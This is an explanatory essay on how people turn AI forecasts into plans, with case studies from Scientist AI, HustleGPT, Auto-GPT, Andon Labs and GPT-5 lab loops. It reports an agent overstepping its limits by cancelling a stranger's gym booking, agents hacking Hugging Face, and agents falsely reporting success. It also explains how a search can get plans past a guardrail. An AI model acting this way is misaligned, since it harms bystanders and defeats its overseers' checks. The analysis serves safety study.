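A stable forecast also may not get the best possible score. Suppose an oracle has the correct function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p and picks p to minimise its expected squared penalty, which is 0.1 + 0.3p. The self-confirming forecast of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.16, while a forecast of 0 gives only 0.10. The oracle would therefore get its best score by announcing that failure is impossible, although one bank in ten would still fail. This false forecast happens to help the banks. But if f gave the probability that a patient recovers, and doctors made more effort for patients with better forecasts, the oracle would get its best score by telling them that recovery was impossible,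 and the patient's real chance would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this gap is normal under fairly mild assumptions. The forecast that maximises the expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is released, unless the forecast is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their simulations with simple artificial response functions, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes/no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

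Ordinary retraining avoids this incentive because it fits each model to data that earlier forecasts produced and never rewards a forecast for its own effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts most algorithmic remedies by whether they are meant to achieve stability or optimality. It also lists non-algorithmic remedies, such as monitoring and governance. It assigns all high-impact uses, including credit scoring and bail decisions, to governance, however strong the feedback is.

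### A set of answers in place of one

When several forecasts would confirm themselves, someone or something has to choose which to publish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves this choice to a scaffold that follows explicit, audited criteria. Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. He accepts that answers will influence people, since that is why they consult an oracle, and is concerned only with the freedom to choose which influence to have.

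In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that forecast come true. So would announcing 0.8, but that forecast is unstable, because a slight change in it would send later forecasts towards 0.1 or 0.9. Whichever of these numbers the oracle reports, it makes a decision about her company that she didn't ask it to make.

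Heitzig requires the reported set to consist of exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it. For example, a reader who hears "between 0.2 and 0.3" may settle on 0.25 and act on that. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but there is always a smallest one, and the oracle reports that. Requiring only that the set still contain the true probability after people have read it would be too weak, because {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify, so the oracle would still have to choose, and the whole range from 0 to 1 also qualifies but is useless.

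The search builds a set of probabilities, starting with the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer. It adds the probability that would result from announcing that value, then the probabilities that would result from announcing any part of the set so far, and continues until nothing new appears. If the question isn't performative, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The calculation becomes easy if the oracle reports only intervals. Heitzig proved that, under certain conditions, the interval runs from the no-answer probability to the value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The conditions are that the probability resulting from the announcement of a single number changes continuously and never falls as that number rises, and that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those that the numbers in it would produce. For f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p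 and a no-answer probability of 0.3, the successive values are 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on towards 0.2, so the oracle would report "between 0.2 and 0.3". If readers settle on any number in that range, the resulting probability lies between 0.2 and 0.25, which is still within the reported range.

For the startup, the smallest set depends heavily on the starting point. In Heitzig's example, the no-answer probability is 0.4. Since this is below the threshold at 0.8, the search moves down towards 0.1 and never finds 0.8 or 0.9. The founder would receive a mostly pessimistic answer that doesn't show that a prediction of success could also confirm itself. Heitzig offers an alternative that includes every self-confirming number from the start, which gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9 for the startup. He calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision. The designer makes it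 in advance, so the oracle can't change it to suit a particular question, but the designer still has some discretion.

The proposal is mathematical, with a small numerical example, and Heitzig leaves open how an oracle would learn the responses it needs. The oracle has to estimate what would happen after every set it might announce, but it only observes what follows the one it does announce. With the wider answer, the people reading it also determine which of the oracle's possibilities comes true. The founder still has to decide how hard to work and how much money to raise. If she and her investors settle on 0.9 and act accordingly, the startup will probably succeed, and if they settle on 0.1, it will probably fail.

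## Scientist AI and how forecasts become plans when a user chooses by them

The founder in Heitzig's example asked how likely her startup was to succeed. She could instead ask how likely it is to succeed if she moves to a bigger city, cuts her prices, or hires a salesperson, and then choose the option with the highest probability. The oracle would still give her only forecasts, but she would be using them as advice. If she came back every month with the results, she would have something close to a plan.

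The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed Scientist AI, which would only explain and forecast, and they recognise that people could turn its forecasts into plans by using them to choose actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the idea without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June 2026, revised July 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the safety of Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor.

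### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control risks that worry them. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals, and it would have very few affordances because it could only output probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, since an agent needs some lasting memory to hold on to a goal.

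The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* begins with training data in which software marks every record as either a direct observation or a claim somebody made. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The record shows only that the company said this on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Text in which people express goals then serves as evidence about those people, which should give the Predictor less reason to imitate them.

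Developers then train the Predictor towards a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad range of explanations of the world and giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Q(y | x) is the Predictor's estimate of the probability that y is true, given x. The data stay fixed throughout a training run, and training may not reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers cause. For example, developers may not choose between two saved versions by checking which one's published forecasts turned out better. They can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

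The Predictor treats its published answers as interventions, so publishing one can change its forecasts of later events but not its estimates of earlier ones. It can therefore estimate what publishing a particular answer would cause, but its training does not depend on whether those effects are good or bad.

A separate scaffold controls which answers to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate the odds of a specified harm with and without the release of an answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of those odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the probability of harm is 1 per cent without the release and 2 per cent with it. The log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. This check covers more than Byrnes's rule about pixels on a screen, because the odds of harm depend partly on what the operator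 would do with the answer.

### Choosing by forecast

The founder's method fits on one line:

a* = argmax Q(goal | do(a), history)

Here a* is the action a for which the Predictor gives her goal the highest probability, and the history contains all relevant events so far. The expression do(a) means that she makes the action happen. Companies that cut their prices may fail more often because many of them were already in trouble, but she wants to know what a price cut would cause at her own company.

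Suppose the forecasts of success are 0.2 for moving to a bigger city, 0.5 for cutting prices and 0.7 for hiring a salesperson. Picking an action at random would give her a 0.47 chance of success, the average of the three. Hiring the salesperson raises it to 0.7. The improvement comes from her using the forecasts to choose, since the Predictor made three honest estimates and recommended nothing.

A month later, the salesperson has found customers, but deliveries are late. The founder adds this to the history and asks about three more actions. The forecasts are now 0.4 for advertising, 0.6 for changing nothing and 0.8 for hiring a courier, so she hires a courier. The Predictor stores nothing from the first month, so the plan continues only because she keeps the record.

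Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of loop as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, and they warn that a user could do this without meaning to. The founder supplies a goal, the means to act and a memory, all of which the designers left out.

With four options in each of five rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of actions, but the founder needs only 4 × 5 = 20 forecasts. Suppose that exactly one sequence leads to success, and that the Predictor calculates each forecast as if she will choose at random in later rounds. In the first round, the right action has a 1 in 256 chance of success and the other three have none. If she keeps choosing the right action, its forecast rises to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1 in the later rounds. By always taking the action with the highest forecast, she finds the one sequence that works.

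A real Predictor would probably not be accurate enough to distinguish a probability of 1 in 256 from zero. But if the history shows that she always follows the highest forecast, an accurate Predictor could give the right first action a probability close to 1. The forecast for her first step would then depend on her continuing to consult the Predictor, much as Armstrong expected the best plans to bring people back for more advice.

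### Four kinds of question

How much of the work the founder does herself depends on what she asks.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer provides | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | "How likely is my company to survive the year?" | The odds as things stand | Thinking of options, judging their effects, choosing and acting |
| Conditional forecast | "How likely is it to survive if I cut prices?" | The likely effect of one option | Thinking of options, choosing and acting |
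| Planning query | "What should I do over the next five months so that it survives?" | The options and a choice among them | Setting the goal, accepting or refusing the plan, and acting |
| Policy query | "What rule should I follow each month, whatever happens?" | A choice for every situation that may arise | Setting the goal, accepting or refusing the rule, recognising which situation has arisen, and acting |

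The Predictor in the 2026 design returns only probabilities, so for a planning query, a scaffold or another AI model that the scaffold calls has to propose plans for it to evaluate. The 2025 version could also learn to generate answers in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose it has data on many similar companies. Equal numbers of them took each of the founder's first three options, and each option succeeded at the rate forecast for her. If she asks what a successful company did, the 2025 version generates "hired a salesperson" with probability 0.7/1.4 = 0.5, "cut prices" with probability 0.36 and "moved" with probability 0.14.

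If the user does whatever the predictor answers, her chance of success is about 0.56, compared with 0.47 for a random choice, even though she never asked for the best action. Bengio and colleagues warn that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation. They also expect that the risks of instrumental subgoals, such as gaining power, could return once people ask for plans.

Even a small policy query can have a huge number of possible answers. If each of the founder's five rounds can go well or badly, a rule has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. With four options in each, there are 4³¹ possible rules, or about 4.6 billion billion. An operator who asks for a policy sees only the rule that the search returned and has to trust whatever did the searching, whereas conditional forecasts would show her every option she rejects.

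### Agency in code or in people

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* accepts that useful systems may need agency, and places that agency in explicit, audited scaffold code or in human processes outside the software. This keeps the system's goals and actions visible instead of hidden in the Predictor's learned weights.

Scientific research is one intended use of Scientist AI. In the cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, the AI forms theories from existing data and proposes experiments likely to show which theory is right. People close the loop by running the experiments and adding the results to the data. The loop has the modest goal of reducing uncertainty, which is explicit in the formula for choosing between experiments. The AI would do much of the choosing, scientists would do the physical work, and a guardrail would reject dangerous or unethical experiments.

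In Lu and Bengio's arrangement, the Predictor does the same job as it did for the founder, but code does most of her part in the loop. People set the goals, the limits on what the system may do and the acceptable level of risk, and they decide which actions need human approval. A scaffold makes the plan and proposes the actions. If it proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with preset thresholds before allowing the installation.

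The safety guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, and don't cover plans that form when a user chooses by its forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Its scope also excludes deliberate misuse, the safety of agentic scaffolds, and systems in which several Predictors interact.

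These exclusions matter because of how the safety argument works. According to its main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with about the same error, and C limits how far training can increase that share. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the argument that both are small is informal. It rests on the idea that a Predictor could cause serious harm from behind the guardrail only by repeatedly underestimating the risk in a coordinated way. The paper's example is a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 risky exchanges for each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale.

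An operator who chooses by forecasts can supply the coordination that a randomly flawed Predictor lacks. The founder's twenty forecasts were all correct, and together they led her to one of 1,024 possible sequences. If she had wanted to do harm, the guardrail would have needed to recognise what her questions were leading to. An accurate Predictor might do this if it had enough context and the designers had specified that kind of harm.

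Several answers that each raise the risk slightly could still be released. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of the harm by 0.4, and the threshold for each answer is 0.5. The scaffold releases all ten, and if the increases add up, the probability of the harm rises from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. The paper acknowledges that individually acceptable releases could have a larger combined effect, and leaves developers to check or assume that the whole series is safe.

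### Optimisation pressure from honest answers

In an online discussion of the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a defender of oracles argued that acting on an oracle's answers doesn't make it as worrying as a powerful agent. An agent chooses outputs to bring about an outcome even if people try to prevent it, so its outputs have to depend on how people will respond. Except in the case of self-fulfilling forecasts, the standard a truthful oracle uses to choose its answers doesn't depend on that response.

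A critic called this a good point but replied that many people would use an oracle in a very obvious way, by asking it what code to put into a robot and then running that code in the robot. The critic asked whether an oracle trained only to be truthful could exert optimisation pressure, or push the world towards a particular outcome, when people use it this way.

A contrarian founder who always took the action with the lowest forecast illustrates the defender's point. An honest Predictor would still report 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, so she would move to the bigger city, with a 0.2 chance of success. An agent that wanted her company to succeed and knew her habit would instead give the lowest number to hiring a salesperson. But the answer to the critic's question is still yes, because honest forecasts raised the ordinary founder's chances from 0.47 to 0.7. The Predictor does nothing to sustain this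 effect, though, and the founder can end it by choosing differently or by not asking.

The defender agreed that a scaffold connecting an oracle to the world in a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but considered a single written plan much less worrying. One reply called this plausible but not certain. One reason to worry about plans too is that choosing the option with the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose 1,024 plans each have a true 0.5 chance of success, and the Predictor's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.66, so an operator who picks that plan will overestimate its chance of success.

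Errors in the guardrail could do more damage. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and a scaffold keeps varying a harmful plan until one version passes. If the errors are independent, 1,024 attempts have about a 64 per cent chance of getting one through. This can happen without anyone intending it, because when a goal is hard to achieve safely, a scaffold that searches for any plan that achieves the goal and passes the guardrail will tend to find plans that the guardrail wrongly passes. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern about unsafe loopholes, and they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

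### Whether an explicit goal makes the pair safer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a small example of the steering its training rules are meant to prevent. A marker moves one step left or right along a line. If the published forecast of a move to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of that move equals the forecast, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A forecaster could therefore steer the marker towards +10 by publishing 3/4 whenever the marker was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. A Predictor that met the paper's neutrality condition couldn't do this, because any pull towards +10 would have to come with an equal pull towards −10.

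But the scaffold chooses among self-confirming forecasts. A scaffold with the goal of reaching +10 could use the same strategy, and it would get there from zero in an average of 20 steps without publishing an inaccurate forecast.

An auditor could find this goal in the scaffold's code, whereas a similar goal in the Predictor's weights might go unnoticed. The marker would move the same way in both cases. Making the goal explicit therefore improves safety only if someone reads it, can tell what pursuing it would lead to, and has the power to change it.

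The auditor might also need to find out who set the goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls it an "old reflex" to object that software can't have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent and not from any human.

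A person who gives an AI agent a harmless goal may not know what means it will use. Lu and Bengio recount a news report about an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the waiting list. He told it to reverse this, but it couldn't. If he had been choosing among conditional forecasts, he could have seen the option "cancel someone else's place" and rejected it, provided the forecast described it that plainly.

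When the scaffold is a person, the goal may not be visible in the queries. A planning query has to state what the operator wants, but a request for a conditional forecast only has to name an event. A regulator trying to save a bank and a speculator hoping to ruin it could each ask how likely the bank is to fail after each of the same three announcements. Their query logs would be identical, and they would receive the same honest answers. The regulator would then try to bring about the announcement with the lowest probability of failure, and the speculator would try to bring about the one with the highest.

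## HustleGPT, a person who did what the chatbot said

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Jackson Greathouse Fall, a brand designer in Oklahoma City, told the model that it had $100 and should make as much money as it could. This first message stated his goal, whereas the regulator and the speculator could keep theirs out of their questions. GPT-4 could only return text in a chat window, so it worked as an oracle, and Fall promised to carry out all its instructions. He also invited his Twitter followers to watch.

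### The terms

*OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) printed the whole prompt. The prompt named the model HustleGPT and gave it the "only goal" of turning the $100 into as much money as possible, as quickly as possible, without doing anything illegal. Fall would be its liaison with the physical world, follow all its instructions and keep it updated on the cash total, and the prompt ended with "No manual labor."

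That last condition came from an earlier attempt. Concha (2023) recounts in *HustleGPT* that Fall first asked GPT-4, as a joke, to play a ruthless entrepreneur with no moral compass, and it refused. He then asked for a law-abiding entrepreneur, and it told him to buy a used lawnmower for $50, print flyers and mow his neighbours' lawns. This may have been the soundest idea of the venture, since people do pay to have their lawns mown, but Fall wanted to stay at his computer, so he ruled out manual labour and asked again.

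### What the model proposed and what Fall did

GPT-4's next plan was an affiliate website, which earns a commission when readers buy products through its links. The plan called for Fall to pick a subject. Two days later, he told The Startup Ideas Podcast that he had refused because the model was supposed to be "in the driver's seat". GPT-4 then picked eco-friendly products and the name Green Gadget Guru. The first web address it suggested was over budget, so Fall bought another for $8.16 and paid $28 for hosting.

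In his Twitter thread, Fall (2023) described the work step by step. GPT-4 wrote a prompt for the image generator DALL-E to make a logo. Fall thought this was a bad idea but entered the prompt word for word, then redrew the result as closely as he could in Illustrator. The model specified the page layout, down to a five-column grid of product categories, and wrote an article about kitchen gadgets that named real products. Fall put the unfinished site online because the model told him to. It also told him to spend $40 on Facebook and Instagram ads.

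By then strangers were offering money and help, and Fall passed their offers to the model and acted on its replies. A web developer wanted a share of the profits instead of a fee. GPT-4 first suggested 1 to 2 per cent, then offered 1.5 per cent of revenue, which would become his after one year, and the developer accepted. When CNN asked Fall for an interview, the model advised him to use his airtime to recruit a web designer and a writer.

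### What the plan earned and what the publicity earned

Fall reported a balance of $163.84 at the end of the first day, including $100 from an investor. Without that money he would have had $63.84, because he had spent $36.16 and sold nothing.

The investor received 4 per cent of revenue for the $100. A later one paid $500 for 2 per cent, from which Fall calculated that the company was worth $25,000. If the two stakes were comparable, the price of one percentage point had risen from $25 to $250, although the site still had no sales. The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* puts the total at about $7,800 after four days. (Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023) says that he raised $1,378.84, but his thread gives that figure as the cash balance.)

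Revenue was much smaller. By 22 March Fall was claiming $130, and Mercury reports that most of it came from promoted tweets and none from sales. The podcast's host, Greg Isenberg, paid $65 for one promotion, equal to half the total. In *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?*, the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré found the $130 odd because she had seen no advertisements or affiliate links on the website, but the promoted tweets would explain most of it.

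The affiliate plan earned nothing, and nearly all the money came from the publicity. Fall's following grew from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 in the first few days. He told the podcast that he had posted the thread for his friends and hadn't planned for it to spread. Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4 proposed the thread. Because people were paying to be part of the experiment, the case is poor evidence of how well the model could plan a business.

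On 12 April, Fall announced that he would prioritize his other work over HustleGPT. The site still contained placeholder text, and some followers accused him of running a grift. He had earlier explained the delays to Harrison Dupré as an "AI directed website moving at human speed". When she checked some months later, the site was gone, and she couldn't find out whether the contributions had been spent on the business.

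### What Fall decided in spite of his promise

The eight roles divide as follows:

| Role | Who filled it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Fall | Chose profit, ruled out crime and manual labour, and on the second day set a target of $100,000 |
| Framing the question | Fall | Wrote the prompts, drawing on what he knew about starting a business |
| Choosing among answers | Mostly GPT-4 | Picked the business, its name, the page layout and the terms for investors |
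| Checking | Fall, rarely | Kept to the budget for the web address, but held back his professional opinion of the logo |
| Carrying out | Fall, later with helpers | Bought the address, built the site and posted the advertisements |
| Observing and reporting back | Fall | Relayed the balance, the offers and CNN's request |
| Remembering | Both | The chat held the conversation, and Fall tracked the money |
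| Stopping | Fall | Turned to other work after four weeks |

Fall tried to make as few decisions as he could. He told Concha that he wrote his prompts to give GPT-4 "the illusion of free rein and control". It was an illusion because he still decided how much control to give. He used his authority over the model to make it choose the site's subject so that he wouldn't have to. Other people who tried the prompt handed over less control. The prompt produced different businesses for different users, and one user steered his towards non-alcoholic beer because he already cared about it.

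Fall made the decisions that most affected the outcome. He rejected the first plan, published the experiment and eventually stopped working on it. After he ruled out manual labour, he and GPT-4 found another business together, but he alone responded to the discovery that the audience was worth more than the website. While GPT-4 was advising him to hire people to finish the website, he founded Makeshift, a community for people experimenting with AI. He came up with the idea without ChatGPT, and the community had more than 2,800 members by mid-April.

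He contradicted himself when explaining why the experiment was safe. On The Startup Ideas Podcast he said he felt safe because HustleGPT couldn't take any real action itself and everything "still has to go through me". He then said he would never make a decision and would send every offer to the bot. If he kept that promise, having everything go through him offered no protection. He had already shown with the lawnmower that he would refuse a plan he disliked, so the real safeguard was that he didn't fully mean the promise. None of GPT-4's later instructions were dangerous enough to test this.

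### Code takes over the relay

Isenberg asked Fall what he wished GPT-4 could do. Fall wanted it to act on a user's behalf. It could write the code for a web page in minutes, but he still had to log in, paste the code, run it, fix it and publish the page.

Programmers built a rough version of this within weeks. Auto-GPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released at the end of March 2023, was a program built around OpenAI's models. The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals, which the program sent to the model with a list of commands, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. The model replied with its reasoning and one command. Auto-GPT displayed the command, ran it once the user approved, and sent the model a new prompt that included the result.

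The program took over carrying out steps, reporting the results and remembering them, at least for work a computer could do. It also framed every question after the first. By default, the user could still check each step and stop the program. The user could also approve a batch of steps in advance or switch on "continuous mode", which removed the approvals. The project's instructions advised against this mode, warning that it might run forever or do things the user wouldn't normally authorise. Users who chose it still controlled the goal and could interrupt the program, but they no longer had a regular occasion to do either.

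BabyAGI, a much shorter program that the investor Yohei Nakajima released a few days later, took over a different part of the operator's work. The user gave it an objective and a first task. The program called the model once to attempt the task, again to write new tasks based on the result, and a third time to put the list in order. It stored the results and retrieved relevant ones for later tasks. In the first version, the model could only "do" a task by writing text about it, so BabyAGI automated the prompting and record-keeping, but a person still had to carry out any actions the text called for.

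Neither program worked well in 2023. They often repeated a failed step, got sidetracked or reported success too early, and every extra call to the model cost money. A human relay would have noticed most of these failures. Later models made the same loop far more dependable, and many of the products on sale by the end of 2025 used it.

### Agents that hire people

A scaffold can replace someone who pastes code into a website, but it can't do physical work such as stacking shelves. Some laboratories use robots for that kind of work. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in real businesses, has its agents hire people instead.

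*Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company gave its office agent, Bengt, the task of getting a gym assembled. Bengt found a worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching, though he had guessed from its voice that it was an AI and had no complaints. Fall had offered to act for a model that couldn't act itself, whereas Bengt could search, phone and pay, and needed a person only for the physical work.

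The company's larger experiment is Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. As Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and put an agent called Luna in charge. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card, an internet connection and instructions to run a shop at a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. People had again set the goal, which was almost the same as HustleGPT's.

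Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, therefore overstates the agent's independence when he describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna generated 13 days after the opening, claims that the agent approved orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards without anyone's permission. Both accounts could be true if those orders were small, but an agent's description of its own autonomy is weak evidence.

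The shop's first dismissal shows how Luna and the humans divided the work. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought the humans seemed to have led the agent to its decision. I think that is right, because Andon Labs had signalled that there was a problem and told Luna where to look. People framed the question, checked the answer and acted on it, much as an oracle's operator would.

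The business results are poor so far. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much. Rent for five months comes to $37,500, at the $7,500 a month given in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). etailment also reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for it themselves.

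People hired to carry out an agent's plans can thus end up checking them too. Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could catch the mistake because they knew the kitchen, but they had not set the café's goal, and the company held the power to shut the experiment down. Fall had set the goal, carried out the plans and checked them himself, and he could also end the experiment.

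Someone hired for a single errand knows much less about the plan. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in February 2026. The website lets AI agents search for people by skill and location, assign them tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. A worker who collects a parcel may have no way of knowing what it is for, or whether the request originally came from a person or another agent. The company also lists collecting data for AI and robotics firms among the site's uses, and those firms presumably set the goals for that work.

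AI agents may do little hiring on RentAHuman. The Decoder suspected in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* that the site was a joke. A reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*, 2026). Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One task offered $40 for collecting a package from the post office. Thirty people applied, but the task was still not done.

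## GPT-5 in the laboratory, from human hands to robot arms

Scientists who carry out an AI system's instructions in a laboratory usually know what the instructions are for and have the training to follow them well. OpenAI evaluated its own language model GPT-5, released in August 2025, in two projects that put such scientists into a closed loop. Scientists did nearly all the physical work in the first project, which OpenAI published in December 2025, while robots did most of it in the second, from February 2026.

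### Five rounds at the bench

OpenAI ran the first project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. OpenAI had led the start-up's $15 million funding round a month earlier, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025), so Red Queen Bio wasn't an independent partner.

The task was molecular cloning, a routine procedure with two steps. Scientists join pieces of DNA into a ring, then get bacteria to take up the ring and grow into colonies. The more correct colonies they get from the same amount of DNA, the more efficient the procedure. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the loop that the two companies used to improve the joining step:

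1. GPT-5 received a standard prompt and proposed 8 to 10 variants of a commercial method.
2. Scientists carried out the variants, postponing any that needed materials they didn't have.
3. They counted the colonies and compared each count with the unmodified method's.
4. They put the best results into the next prompt.

Over five rounds, the scientists tested 44 variants. Apart from clarifying questions, they gave the model no guidance, so that OpenAI could credit any new idea to GPT-5. But the fixed prompts kept the model proposing new ideas, and OpenAI thinks that refining the good ones further would probably have brought larger gains. An ordinary operator who saw a promising variant would have asked GPT-5 to refine it.

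The whole procedure became 79 times as efficient, but the feedback loop accounts for only a small part of that. After five rounds of feedback, the best variant of the joining step gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The bacterial step improved 36-fold without a loop. GPT-5 proposed 13 changes in a single round, and scientists tested them all and kept the best one. (If the two gains had multiplied exactly, the total would have been about 94-fold.)

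A 2.6-fold gain is still respectable, since the most notable earlier improvement OpenAI cites for this type of method was about 2.5-fold. But OpenAI doesn't expect the new version to replace the standard one in most laboratories, because the standard one is simpler and more robust. Miles Wang, who worked on the project at OpenAI, said in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* that "it's not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology," though he called it a novel improvement.

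During the five rounds, the scientists measured each variant only once. Picking the best of several uncertain results tends to select overestimates, just as picking the plan with the highest forecast does. A lucky result could therefore go into the next prompt and lead GPT-5 to build on an improvement that didn't exist.

Something like this seems to have happened, because many of the top eight variants showed smaller effects when the scientists retested them. OpenAI suspects that one family of variants was very sensitive to small differences in handling, so a single lucky result could carry the whole family into later rounds. The strongest variant to survive the retest came from the fifth round, and its final figures come from three independent experiments. The scientists also tested GPT-5's explanation of why this variant worked, which was that the two proteins it added acted together. With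 either protein alone, the method did worse than the original.

These checks came after the last round. While the loop was running, the scientists reported what they saw and let the model interpret it.

### What people had settled beforehand

OpenAI says the only human intervention was scientists carrying out the procedures and uploading the data. That is roughly true of the five rounds, but people had made several decisions before the first one. They chose the task, the starting method and the measure of success. They picked a harmless test system because biological advice could help someone make a weapon, and their prompt ruled out at least one class of ingredient. They also decided that only the best results would go back to the model.

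Jackson Fall could reject HustleGPT's plans, and did so when he didn't want to mow lawns. The scientists at Red Queen Bio wrote down their preferences in advance and then agreed not to steer GPT-5. It was pursuing a goal that other people had chosen, within limits they had set, though an observer who saw only the five rounds might conclude that it was running the laboratory.

### The same instructions for a robot

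Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails also built a robot that could follow cloning instructions written in plain English. A language model translated the instructions into actions, cameras located the equipment, and a planning program worked out the robot's movements. The companies had the robot carry out the standard method and the best variant from GPT-5's first round.

The variant produced 2.39 times as many colonies as the standard method when people did the work and 2.13 times as many when the robot did, or 89 per cent of the human ratio. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies in total as people did.

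The human's higher colony count matters to someone who needs colonies, but the purpose of a loop is mainly to find out which variant did better, and the robot's results showed this correctly despite its low counts. Low counts do make comparisons less reliable. If a person gets 400 colonies and the robot gets 40, chance alone will typically shift the first count by 5 per cent and the second by 16 per cent. The robot's counts would usually still show a difference as large as the one in this test, but they might not reveal a small improvement.

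The robot repeated a comparison between two known procedures and did not take over the human operators' role in the loop. Its developers had tuned it for this kind of cloning.

### Robots inside the loop

For the second project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to make a protein more cheaply without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, is the main account of the project. All of them were current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work.

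GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held up to 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each. Software checked that the laboratory could make the plate, robots filled and incubated it, and an instrument measured how much protein each well had produced. More software sent the results back to GPT-5. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model needed about an hour to analyse the data and propose new experiments, whereas the mixtures usually had to incubate for 20 hours. The project ran six rounds in six months.

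The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, set by a group led by the bioengineer Michael Jewett. It also yielded 27 per cent more protein per litre.

The two laboratories shared out the operator's roles in different ways:

| Role | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|
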